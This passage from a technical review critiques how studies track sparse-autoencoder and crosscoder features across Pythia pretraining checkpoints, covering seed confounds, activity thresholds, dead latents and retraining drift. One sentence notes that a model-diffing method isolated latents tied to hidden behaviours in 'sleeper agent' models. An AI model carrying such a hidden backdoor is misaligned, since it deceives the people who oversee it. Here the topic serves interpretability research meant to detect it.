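The same objection applies to the study's prediction of persistence. Firing patterns at step 1,000 predicted which latents would persist with an AUROC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. But Lim and colleagues kept the model fixed and still reached 0.87 when they used six statistics from a single dictionary to predict which latents would reappear under other seeds.

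In another test, Stecher and colleagues replaced the persistent latents' final decoder directions with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M, about as much as removing the latents did. They conclude that most of the latents' importance depends on directions that the model adjusts later in training. A rotation of the activation space between the two checkpoints would also produce this result, because the old directions would then point the wrong way in the final model.

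### What the authors' controls test

Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, and each time at least 70% of them were broad when they first appeared. Stecher and colleagues do not make clear whether the new seeds were for the SAEs or for the language models. In either case, similar totals do not show that the same latents persisted; showing that would have required a same-checkpoint control.

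They also trained SAEs on more data for more steps, but kept the expansion factor at 64. This tests for undertraining, but not for splitting, hedging or absorption, which all change with width.

They checked for absorption in the links between latents. A link connects a broad latent to a narrower one at another layer if the broad one fires on enough of the narrower one's tokens. By the end of training, chains of these links connect 64% of the active latents in Pythia-160M to a persistent latent. Absorption could create misleading hierarchies, so they compared the eight tokens on which each linked latent fires most strongly. In 99.6% of the 916 links among persistent latents, the two latents shared fewer than four of these tokens. They conclude that the broad latents predict the contexts of the narrow ones instead of forming a taxonomy with them, and that absorption therefore does not explain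 the hierarchy.

This check can't rule out absorption, because absorption reduces overlap. If a more specific latent has absorbed "short" from a latent for words beginning with S, "short" will not be among the general latent's top tokens. If the general latent has stopped firing on "short" completely, the two latents may never fire together, and then the method would not link them. A linear probe for a known general feature, as in the first-letter experiment, would be a better test.

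### Birth rates and the spacing of checkpoints

Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training, and about another tenfold after that. They count a birth once for every sampled token on which the new latent fires, so latents that fire on more tokens count for more. The table gives their totals in thousands.

| Training steps | Pairs of checkpoints compared | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
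|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288 | 1,414 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154 | 287 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | 91 | 82 |

These totals imply that the rate per step fell 75-fold for Pythia-160M and 44-fold for Pythia-410M between the first two periods. But both periods contain only one comparison, and the second is nine times as long. If every comparison produced the same number of false births, the rate would fall ninefold even if the model never changed. The spacing of the checkpoints can't explain the fall in the totals, which is about eightfold for the smaller model and fivefold for the larger.

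Many latents at step 1,000 might lack a partner at step 0 only because dictionaries trained at step 0 are hard to reproduce. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 agreed poorly across seeds. The number of active latents is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. In Pythia-160M, the four dictionaries for step 0 had 3,327 active latents in total, while those for the final checkpoint had 2,408.

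Still, a model that starts with random weights must change a great deal in its first thousand steps. *Learning to Read Out* provides independent evidence of this, because it fits one shared dictionary to Pythia's unembedding matrix at every checkpoint instead of matching separate dictionaries. It finds that the main reorganisation of that matrix happens between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. This supports an early period of rapid change, but not the 40-fold figure.

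The later totals are evidence against a very high rate of false births. An active latent must fire on at least 100 sampled tokens, so the 91,000 birth tokens after step 10,000 in Pythia-160M represent at most 910 births. Over four comparisons, that is an average of at most about 8% of the active latents per comparison. In Paulo and Belrose's seed control, 58% of latents had no counterpart. If the published totals include every unmatched latent, false births must have been much rarer here, possibly because Stecher and colleagues match by activation and only consider latents that fire often.

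### The activity threshold

A latent counts as alive if it fires on at least 0.5% of the 20,000 sampled tokens, or 100 tokens. This limits how many latents can be alive. Each token can activate 32 latents, so a layer has at most 640,000 activations, and at most 6,400 of the 49,152 latents (13%) in a Pythia-160M dictionary can pass the threshold. The average latent fires on only 13 tokens. After step 0, between 568 and 963 latents passed at layers 2, 5 and 8, less than 2% of each dictionary.

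Lim and colleagues set a threshold rate about 65 times lower, at 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, and 95% of their Pythia-160M latents pass. Their dictionary has a quarter as many latents and allows 64 to fire at once, so each latent also fires more often on average. A fixed threshold therefore excludes a larger share of the latents in a wide dictionary than in a narrow one, even when both are trained on the same model.

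If matching includes only latents that pass the threshold, a latent that crosses it between checkpoints counts as a birth or death. A slight difference between the two dictionaries is enough to cause this. It is not ordinary sampling noise, because every checkpoint processes the same tokens.

Many latents are close enough to the 100-token cutoff for this to matter. In the final Pythia-410M checkpoint, about three quarters of the active latents are leaves. Their median firing rate is 0.9%, so half of the leaves fire on between 100 and roughly 180 tokens. The median root fires on 4.8% of tokens, or 960.

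Suppose that a typical root and a typical leaf each split evenly into two while the model stays the same. The root's children each fire on 2.4% of tokens, so one counts as stable and the other as a birth. The leaf's children each fire on 0.45% of tokens, which is below the threshold, so the study would record one death and no births for the leaf, even though each child has an activation similarity of 0.71 with its parent. Absorption that removed half of a latent's firings would also affect roots and leaves unequally in this way.

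Researchers could reduce these errors by searching the excluded latents before they declare a birth or death. They could also repeat the counts at several thresholds.

### Do broad features survive longer?

The study's largest difference in survival is between broad and narrow latents. Stecher and colleagues grouped the latents active at step 1,000 by firing entropy, which rises when a latent's activation is spread over more tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

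A survival rate of 43% would leave about 340 latents from the broadest quarter in Pythia-160M, but only 37 persistent latents are stable at all six checkpoints. Elsewhere, the paper describes persistent latents as also being roots whose decoder directions steadily approach their final values. These extra conditions may explain the difference, but the stated definition doesn't include them.

Survival requires five matches in a row, so moderate differences in the match rate produce very large differences in survival. An average match rate of 84% per comparison gives 43% survival, and 36% gives 0.6%. The 72-fold gap between broad and narrow latents could therefore come from a match rate only 2.3 times as high for the broad ones.

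Narrow latents might match less often simply because dictionaries reproduce them less reliably. On GPT-2, unstable latents fired less often than stable ones. But firing frequency was a poor predictor of stability in Lim and colleagues' experiments, with an AUROC of only 0.57 on Pythia-160M. Their SAEs were trained on far more data, so frequency might matter more in the briefly trained dictionaries used here. The low number of late births suggests that narrow latents matched fairly well in the second half of training. If poor reproducibility caused the gap, it probably did so mainly at the early checkpoints.

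A same-checkpoint control would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionaries. Researchers could train six SAEs with different seeds on the checkpoint at step 1,000, match them in a chain as if they came from six successive checkpoints, and calculate survival separately for each quarter of firing breadth. They should then do the same at step 143,000. In both cases they should keep the activity threshold, so that the control includes false deaths from latents that cross it.

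The table shows how the correction would work with invented control match rates of 90% for broad latents and 45% for narrow ones.

| | Broad latents | Narrow latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reported survival | 43% | 0.6% |
| Match rate between seeds (invented) | 90% | 45% |
| Survival over five matches if the model did not change | 59% | 1.8% |
| Reported survival divided by that figure | 73% | 33% |

In this example, broad features would still survive more often, but by a factor of about two instead of 72. The correction assumes that matching errors are independent of one another and of whether a feature really survives.

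### How latents die and how training revives them

The 0.5% threshold excludes many latents that still fire. Latents that never fire are hard to revive because training adjusts a latent's weights according to how its activation affects the error. If ReLU or the top-k rule sets that activation to zero on every token, the weights receive no training signal.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that many latents are already dead when training starts. Before the SAE has learned any offsets, the encoder output for a latent with encoder row $w$ is

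$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. The first term is the same for every token. If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it, latents that point away from $\mu$ always have negative outputs. Those that point most nearly along $\mu$ win the top-k competition on almost every token, and the rest never get a place.

The severity depends on $\gamma$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a top-k SAE with $n$ latents, Simon and colleagues estimate the share that starts out dead as

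$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. For a dictionary of 49,152 latents with $k = 32$, the estimate is about 96% when $\gamma$ is 3 and 99.7% when it is 10. Subtracting the mean from the activations stops latents from dying for this reason. They can also die when most of the variance lies in a few directions, or when the learning rate is too high.

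With identical SAE settings, the final share of dead latents was near zero for GPT-2 and 72% for AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Across the layers of another protein model, it ranged from 20% to 80%. A model's activations also change during pretraining, so identical settings may leave different numbers of working latents at different checkpoints. Simon and colleagues did not study checkpoints, so this is an inference.

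Resampling revives dead latents by periodically giving them new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use an auxiliary loss instead. They treat a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. For each input, they select the dead latents with the highest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and train these to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the active latents leave behind:

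$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|^2 .$$

$\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error, and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. The extra term gives the dead latents a training signal even though they don't contribute to $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues also initialize each latent's encoder and decoder to point in the same direction. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without these measures, while 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 with them.

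Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss cannot revive dead latents whose encoder output is negative on every input, because the loss applies ReLU first and so gives them no signal. These latents recover only as the SAE's offset gradually learns the mean. When the mean was large, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

The revival of a dead latent can easily look like the birth of a feature. Suppose a model has the same 900 features at two checkpoints, and each dictionary has 1,000 latents, with each live latent capturing one feature. If 400 latents are dead in the earlier dictionary and 100 in the later one, matching will report at least 300 births. Each new latent may have a clear meaning and a real effect on predictions, since resampling and the auxiliary loss direct dead latents towards what the dictionary had missed. If the two dead counts are swapped,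 the same difference looks like 300 deaths.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how long researchers observe it. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, many latents counted as dead still fired, but at intervals longer than the detection window. The auxiliary loss did not prevent this.

Stecher and colleagues do not describe resampling or an auxiliary loss, and their encoder does not subtract the mean, so the number of working latents in their dictionaries could vary considerably with the activations.

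### The collapse at layer 11

The study's sharpest drop in active latents is at layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the last of its twelve layers, where the number fell from 612 to 39. The study also gives a starting figure of about 426, without explaining the difference, but the drop is clear with either number. It also appears with activity thresholds from 0.1% to 5%, so latents crossing the 0.5% threshold can't explain it.

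| Step | Active latents | Effective rank | Mean length of activation vector | Largest single activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 838 | 191 | 84 | 105 |
| 40,000 | 578 | 85 | 94 | 138 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 84 | 62 | 108 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 28 | 99 | 15 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 13 | 108 | 15 |

Stecher and colleagues calculated the last three columns directly from the model's activations, without an SAE, so the changes in those columns show that the model itself changed. At the other three layers they studied, effective rank had mostly levelled off by step 40,000, and the vectors became shorter instead of longer between steps 80,000 and 120,000.

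More SAE training did not restore the lost latents. At the final step, an SAE trained on 1.28 million tokens had 38 active latents, compared with 37 for the standard one. The paper describes this as ten times the usual budget, which is correct if the usual budget is 128,000 tokens, but the increase is only fivefold if it is 256,000. The paper concludes that the collapse comes from the activations rather than from undertraining.

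Their explanation is geometric. The few dimensions with very large activations disappear, the variance shrinks to about 13 effective dimensions, and the remaining variance shifts towards the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. They argue that an SAE with 32 active latents can't divide this space into sparse parts, so it settles on a fixed set of about 37 latents. They say that these latents fire on every token. That can't be literally true, since only 32 can fire at once, but they evidently fire almost all the time.

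Other work makes this explanation plausible. Gao and colleagues point out that when $k$ approaches the dimension of the activations, an SAE can learn the $k$ directions with the most variance and use them constantly. At layer 11, $k$ is more than twice the effective dimension. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B have more dead latents where the activations have a lower effective rank.

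However, low rank alone does not explain the failure in Pythia-160M. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M, in the middle of that model, has an effective rank of only 6 at the end of training, but its SAE still works. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the failure to low rank combined with the other two changes.

A large mean activation could also be a cause. It would keep about $k$ latents firing constantly and leave the rest dead, which is close to what happened. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) provide indirect evidence for this in *Why do small language models underperform?* They measured the average cosine between the activation vectors of different tokens, which is high when the vectors share a large mean. In the last layer of Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer, it rose abruptly late in training. Larger Pythia models did not show this rise in their last layer,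 and the last layer that Stecher and colleagues tested in Pythia-410M likewise did not collapse.

Godey and colleagues found that loss on the training distribution rises late in training for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, and that in the small models this rise coincides with the change in the last layer. This also contradicts the claim that the collapse did not show in the model's performance. Stecher and colleagues report that validation loss kept falling throughout. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its final one. Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to small models having too few dimensions to represent the full range of next-token probabilities. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar late rise in loss alongside an abrupt drop in the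 effective rank of a weight matrix in Pythia-14M, but concludes that low rank alone does not cause the loss to rise.

The collapse therefore reflects a real change in the model, but it does not show that more than 570 features died. Pythia-160M computes its next-token predictions from the output of its last layer. Its performance declined only moderately, so this output must still contain most of the information needed to choose between thousands of tokens. The SAE did not capture this information. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing them with their average. With the larger training budget, the reconstruction was about as good as the average, even though the number of active latents hardly changed.

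The episode also distorts the whole-model totals. Stecher and colleagues count 366,000 death tokens after step 10,000 in Pythia-160M and 136,000 in Pythia-410M, and attribute the higher figure to layer 11. From the totals alone, a reader might conclude that the smaller model loses far more features late in training.

Retraining the SAEs at steps 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 with the mean subtracted, and with several smaller values of $k$, would test whether the dictionary caused the deaths. Simon and colleagues found that when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension, researchers need to equalise the variance across directions as well as subtract the mean. Layer 11 reportedly ends with an effective rank of 13 out of 768 dimensions, or 1.7%, although the two studies may calculate effective rank differently. If hundreds of latents returned after these corrections and matched those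 from step 80,000, that would show that their features had not died.

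## A dictionary carried forward from one checkpoint to the next

Stecher and colleagues trained every dictionary from scratch, so differences between random seeds could account for some of the feature births and deaths they found. SAE-Track, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2024 and revised in June 2025, avoids this problem by training one dictionary and updating it at each later checkpoint. It appears to be the first systematic use of this design on pretraining checkpoints.

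### How SAE-Track works

Each SAE after the first starts training from the previous SAE's weights (a warm start), so a latent keeps its index across checkpoints. For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE, at step 0, on 300 million tokens. They used 5 million tokens for each of the next four, at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 15 million for each later one. They covered every public checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that. The resulting 57 or so dictionaries took roughly 1.1 billion training tokens in total, whereas training each one on 300 million would take about 17 billion.

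They also trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint. Its loss, reconstruction quality and sparsity were similar to those of the carried-forward SAE. They did not report matching the two dictionaries' latents, so this comparison does not establish whether the dictionaries divide the activations in the same way.

### Maintaining, shifting and grouping

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level latents, which fire mostly on one token, from concept-level latents, which fire on several tokens with related meanings. Token-level latents exist from step 0, when the model's weights are still random, and concept-level latents appear later. Xu and colleagues describe three patterns, illustrated here with latents from layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

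| Pattern | Step 0 | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Grouping | Unrelated text, including "infrastructural" and "Kim" | Mixed text, some of it with "compelling" | "compelling" and "credible" |
| Shifting to a concept | "Cataldo" and "Catalonia" | "Catalan" and "Louisa" | Spanish names, such as "Luis" and "Fernando" |
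| Shifting to another token | "ignorance" | "Function" in code and the French word "graisse" | "Function" in code |

The latent in every row kept its index, but only the "information" latent clearly kept its feature. The latent in the last row changed from "ignorance" to "Function", but this doesn't show that the model's own feature changed in the same way. Another latent may now represent "ignorance", or the dictionary may no longer have a separate latent for it.

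Xu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that strictly tracking the initial latents is not feasible, partly because two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for study rather than for enforcing consistent tracking.

Another of their examples is a latent for "firm" that fires on both meanings at step 0, as in "a firm threat" and "oil firm". By the end of training, the examples it fires on all concern companies. They attribute the change to the model learning to tell the meanings apart. Absorption or splitting could produce the same narrowing if another latent took over "firm" in the sense of "solid". Researchers could test whether a probe can already distinguish the two meanings at the early checkpoint, and whether another latent fires on the missing examples at the later one.

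### The progress measure

To find out whether features form suddenly or gradually, Xu and colleagues measure how similar the model's activations are on tokens that belong together. They select the tokens on which latent $i$ fires strongly in the final dictionary, then run the same tokens through each earlier checkpoint. The progress measure for latent $i$ at step $t$ is

$$M_i(t) = \bar{s}_i(t) - \bar{s}_0(t),$$

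where $\bar{s}_i(t)$ is the average similarity, usually the cosine, between the activation vectors of the selected tokens, and $\bar{s}_0(t)$ is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. The measure is high from the start for token-level latents, because even a random network gives similar activations to the same token in similar contexts. For concept-level latents it rises gradually during training. A second version replaces the activation vectors with the SAE's latent activations.

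The version based on activation vectors needs only the final dictionary, so changes in the dictionaries at earlier checkpoints can't affect it. However, the choice of tokens biases the result towards an increase in closeness. Even if activations wandered at random, a group of tokens chosen for being close together at the end would usually have been further apart before. Researchers could check for this bias by also choosing groups at an early checkpoint and following them forward, or by choosing tokens with labels that don't come from an SAE. Selecting tokens at the end also leaves out any feature that formed and then disappeared.

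The measure $M_i(t)$ also can't exceed 1 minus the similarity of random tokens. Early in the training of one GPT-2 Small replication, nearly all activation vectors pointed in the same direction, so the measure fell almost to zero for every latent. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse and report that it also disrupted the tracking of latents near that point. Only one of the models they tested had a severe collapse, and it came very early, so they recommend analysing the checkpoints after it.

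### What a warm start removes and what it adds

A warm start removes the largest source of false births and deaths in the seed experiments, which is that independently trained dictionaries settle on different latents. The results still depend on the seed, however, because the whole chain descends from one random start. In SAE-Track, the first dictionary learns from a model with random weights, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents learned from such a model were unstable across seeds. A second chain with another seed could therefore give a different history for many individual latents, even if the overall trends agreed.

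Matching by index can also hide a gradual change in what a latent represents. Suppose a latent fires with constant strength on ten equally common words, and at each checkpoint it swaps one of the original words for a new one. Its activation similarity between successive checkpoints is always 0.9, but after ten updates it fires on none of its original words. Researchers should therefore compare each latent with its earliest version as well as with the previous one. When the similarity is low, they should also search the other indices, because the original feature may have moved to another latent.

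Early splits can also persist. At step 0, a dictionary might have a separate latent for each month name. If the model later learns a direction that all twelve names share, each latent can include this direction in its own decoder vector. Since only one month name occurs at a time, the twelve latents need not incur a higher sparsity penalty than a single month latent would, so there is little training pressure to replace them. SAE-Track would then show twelve maintained token-level latents and no new concept, although the model had learned one. Matching the carried-forward dictionary to the one trained from scratch at the final checkpoint would help reveal such cases, especially if the new dictionary had a general latent for months.

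If retraining is short, the dictionary may also fail to keep up with changes in the model. During an update on 15 million tokens, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens receives a training signal 150,000 times, while one that fires on one token in a million receives it 15 times. The rare latent may barely move even if the model has changed. Rare latents could therefore look unusually persistent in a carried-forward dictionary, whereas they look short-lived in separate dictionaries because they reproduce poorly.

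Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's features have adapted to a new checkpoint. *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) reports that an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B, finetuned on 5 million activations from the chat version, had sparsity and reconstruction competitive with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. This supports SAE-Track's small update budget, but only in terms of sparsity and reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that these measures can provide little information about decoder directions. In one test, each decoder direction had to keep a minimum cosine similarity to its random starting value throughout training. The resulting SAEs explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE and only 6% less than the same SAEs trained without the constraint.

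Decoder directions can also keep moving long after reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, eventually reaching 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of the value expected by chance. Updating a dictionary for a new checkpoint can therefore stop too early to follow a change in the model, and it can also move directions that would have moved even if the model had not changed.

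Xu and colleagues exclude dead and nearly inactive latents. This avoids interpreting noise, but it also hides some latents that start or stop firing, a change that none of the three patterns covers. A filter based on the final dictionary removes latents that died during the chain, while one based on the first removes latents that were dead at step 0 and came into use later. Reporting how many latents enter and leave the excluded group at each checkpoint would show the size of the problem.

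### Running the chain backwards

In SAE-Track, the early dictionaries might use up the available latents and leave too few for features that form later. To test this, Xu and colleagues started from the final SAE and updated it backwards through the earlier checkpoints. They found that the progress measure and the alignment of decoder directions followed the same overall pattern as in the forward run, and concluded that the features' convergence in the forward run is not solely an artefact of the order of training.

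Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The progress measure on activation vectors depends only on the model and the tokens selected with the final dictionary, so the direction of the updates can't affect it. If both runs used the same final dictionary, their curves would have to agree. That dictionary would already contain any splits from the forward run, so the backward run would not reveal what the forward run had missed.

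The decoder directions provide a better test. In the forward run, the similarity between a latent's direction and its final direction stays fairly constant at first, rises suddenly, and then levels off. A dictionary that moves less as it accumulates training could produce the levelling off, even if the model changed at a constant rate. In the backward run, the dictionary has had the least training at the late checkpoints, so it would move fastest there if this explanation were right. The agreement between the two runs is evidence against the explanation.

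The backward run does not rule out steady movement caused by retraining. Suppose the model never changes, but each update turns every decoder direction in a new random direction, so that its cosine with the previous version is 0.97. After $m$ updates, the expected cosine with the original is $0.97^m$, which is 0.74 after ten updates and 0.18 after 56. Directions would appear to approach their final values during training, and a chain run in the opposite order would give the same curve. The curve would be steepest at the end, so constant movement can't explain the plateau that Xu and colleagues found, but it could explain some of the drift that continues after a latent's meaning has settled.

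A stronger version of the experiment would compare the forward and backward dictionaries latent by latent at the same checkpoint. If the backward run starts from the forward run's final SAE, the latents have the same indices in both. Any disagreement at a middle checkpoint would then come from the dictionary's history, because the model is the same in both runs.

### Retraining on a frozen checkpoint

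The most direct control is to carry the dictionary forward while the model stays the same. Researchers would copy the dictionary at one checkpoint and continue training it on that checkpoint's activations, with the same number of tokens, learning rate and optimiser settings as a real update. They would repeat this for as many updates as the real chain contains, then label the latents as maintaining, shifting or grouping. Any shift they found would be false, because the model had not changed. The control should start from early, middle and late checkpoints, since a dictionary that is still settling will probably move more.

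*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for the anonymous paper *Retraining Is the Confound*, reports such a test for finetuning. The experiments carried SAEs through checkpoints from supervised finetuning and several reinforcement-learning runs, one of which used shuffled labels. The control, called a null step, retrained the SAEs by the same procedure on the frozen base model. The main comparison at layer 18 includes four real chains and four null chains, each with seven updates.

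The release reports a "share" of 95.1% at this layer for SAEs with a learned firing threshold, or 91.3% after an adjustment for latents that had stopped changing. It does not define "share", but the term seems from context to mean the drift from retraining alone as a percentage of the drift in the real chain. If so, over 90% of the apparent movement would have occurred without any change in the model. The repeated chains differ only in their SAE training, because all the real ones follow the same sequence of finetuned models.

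These percentages should not be applied directly to pretraining. Finetuning usually changes a model much less than early pretraining does, so retraining can easily account for most of the drift. Its share is probably far smaller in Pythia's first few thousand steps, when the model changes rapidly. Late pretraining is more like finetuning, so this control is especially important for the finding that directions keep drifting after a latent's meaning has settled. SAE-Track does not include it.

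When the null chain accounts for only part of the drift, the part due to the change in the model can be roughly estimated. If retraining and the change in the model move a direction independently, their cosines multiply. A cosine of 0.90 across a real update and 0.93 across a null step would then give a cosine of $0.90/0.93 \approx 0.97$ for the change in the model alone. The estimate applies only to averages, and independence is doubtful because a changed model also changes the errors that drive the retraining.

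Changing the training text can also change the dictionary. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* separates this effect from changes in the model by finetuning the dictionary on the new data and the new model in different stages. The method isolated latents linked to hidden behaviours in models trained to act as "sleeper agents", but it is limited to finetuning. For pretraining checkpoints, it would be simpler to use the same text for every dictionary update.

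The opposite control keeps the dictionary fixed while the model changes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, evaluates each new model with both the original SAE and a finetuned copy. If finetuning removes the extra damage seen in these models, the paper attributes that damage to an outdated dictionary; otherwise, it attributes the damage to a change in the representation that finetuning can't correct. With pretraining checkpoints, the model could have changed even if finetuning removed the damage, because a simple rotation of the activations would make the original dictionary outdated in a way that finetuning could correct.

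## One dictionary shared by all checkpoints

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to every checkpoint at once, which avoids repeated retraining and the errors that come from matching two independent dictionaries. Because the checkpoints share its activations, each latent keeps its identity by design, and researchers can follow a feature through changes in its decoder vectors. But splitting and absorption can still occur, and the training objective may assign one feature to different latents at different checkpoints.

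### The decoder norm as a measure of presence

Let $x^{(t)}$ be the activation vector that checkpoint $t$ produces for a token. A crosscoder computes

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_j^{(t)} \cdot x^{(t)} + b_j\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)} + \sum_j h_j\, d_j^{(t)} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function. The encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint, so the activation $h_j$ depends on all of them. Training minimises

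$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x^{(t)} - \hat{x}^{(t)}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_j \Omega\big(h_j \|d_j^{(t)}\|\big) .$$

*Crosscoding Through Time* uses $\Omega(u) = u$, which makes this an L1 penalty. The decoder vectors can have any length because the penalty applies to the product of activation and length.

Researchers use the length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint, called the decoder norm, as a measure of the feature's presence there. If the model learns a feature at step 5,000, a nonzero decoder vector at an earlier checkpoint would add something to the reconstruction that isn't in the activations, which raises both the error and the penalty. Training therefore pushes the early norms towards zero. A norm that rises from zero suggests that the model has learned the feature, and a fall to zero suggests that it has lost it.

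Only the shape of this curve is meaningful. *Learning to Read Out* notes that multiplying a latent's activations by a constant and dividing all its decoder vectors by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so it divides each latent's norms by their maximum. It also scales the data from each checkpoint to a common size, because general growth in the data would otherwise raise every norm.

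### Emergence around step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, mainly at a middle layer. They used all 20 public checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The dictionaries for the smaller model had 6,144 to 98,304 latents (expansion factors of 8 to 128), and the one for the larger model had 32,768 (an expansion factor of 8). At each checkpoint, the crosscoders' reconstruction and sparsity were comparable to those of an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

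Most latents followed one of two patterns. Initialisation latents had a sizeable norm from step 0, when the model's weights were random. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. Emergent latents began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents existed from initialisation.

More complex latents tended to emerge later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each latent peaked. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while latents that detect a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

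Part of this account does not depend on a dictionary. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in a large text sample. Early in training, the predictions approached those frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value achievable using those frequencies alone. This supports the view that the model mainly learns token statistics at first, before most of the new features form.

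To measure how long features last, Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which each emergent latent's norm exceeded 0.3. Most latents exceeded this threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is nearly the maximum, because a latent that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. A latent that forms at step 14,000 and survives for the remaining 90% of training is present at only 12 checkpoints, or 38%, so a short measured lifetime can mean that a latent formed late rather than that it disappeared early.

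The decoder directions of emergent latents before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. After that they rotated gradually, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. A rotation this large would make decoder cosine useless for matching features between checkpoints on either side of step 1,000. However, emergent latents have small norms before that point, and the direction of a very short vector may mostly reflect noise from training the crosscoder. Initialisation latents already have sizeable norms early on, so they would be a better test.

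Ge and colleagues also tested whether the decoder norm reflects a feature's presence. For each latent in their smallest dictionary, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether the latent fired. If a checkpoint represents the feature clearly, the probe's error should be low. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across the 6,144 latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

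This is good evidence that the norm usually follows the feature, but the test lacks a baseline. Many norms rise around step 1,000, and many probe errors probably fall around then, so a latent's norm might also correlate strongly with the probe error of an unrelated latent. The test also used the narrowest of five dictionaries, and wider ones are more likely to divide a feature between latents over time.

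### One concept passed between latents

Ge and colleagues found three latents in their widest dictionary that fire on long passages of repeated text. Each is present for one continuous stretch of training, and the stretches do not overlap. They then searched all five dictionaries for latents with a similar decoder direction (a cosine above 0.7) at any checkpoint.

| Dictionary width | Latents found across training |
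|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one of these latents was active. Someone reading the decoder norms in the widest dictionary would therefore see a series of features disappear, each as another appeared, even though the model represented the same concept throughout. Ge and colleagues suggest that the latents' firing patterns differ subtly because the model refines its features during training. If so, the model does change, but it does not replace the concept with a new one.

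They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often, but give no overall rate. But frequent latents can matter a great deal. Three of the eight latents in the widest dictionary are among the top ten contributors to Pythia-160M's performance on a test of copying repeated sequences.

Something similar may have happened in a test of subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Two latents mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb, one more accurately than the other. These two and a third latent alternate as the largest contributor during training. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing components of its circuit, but the crosscoder may also have divided one improving feature between latents.

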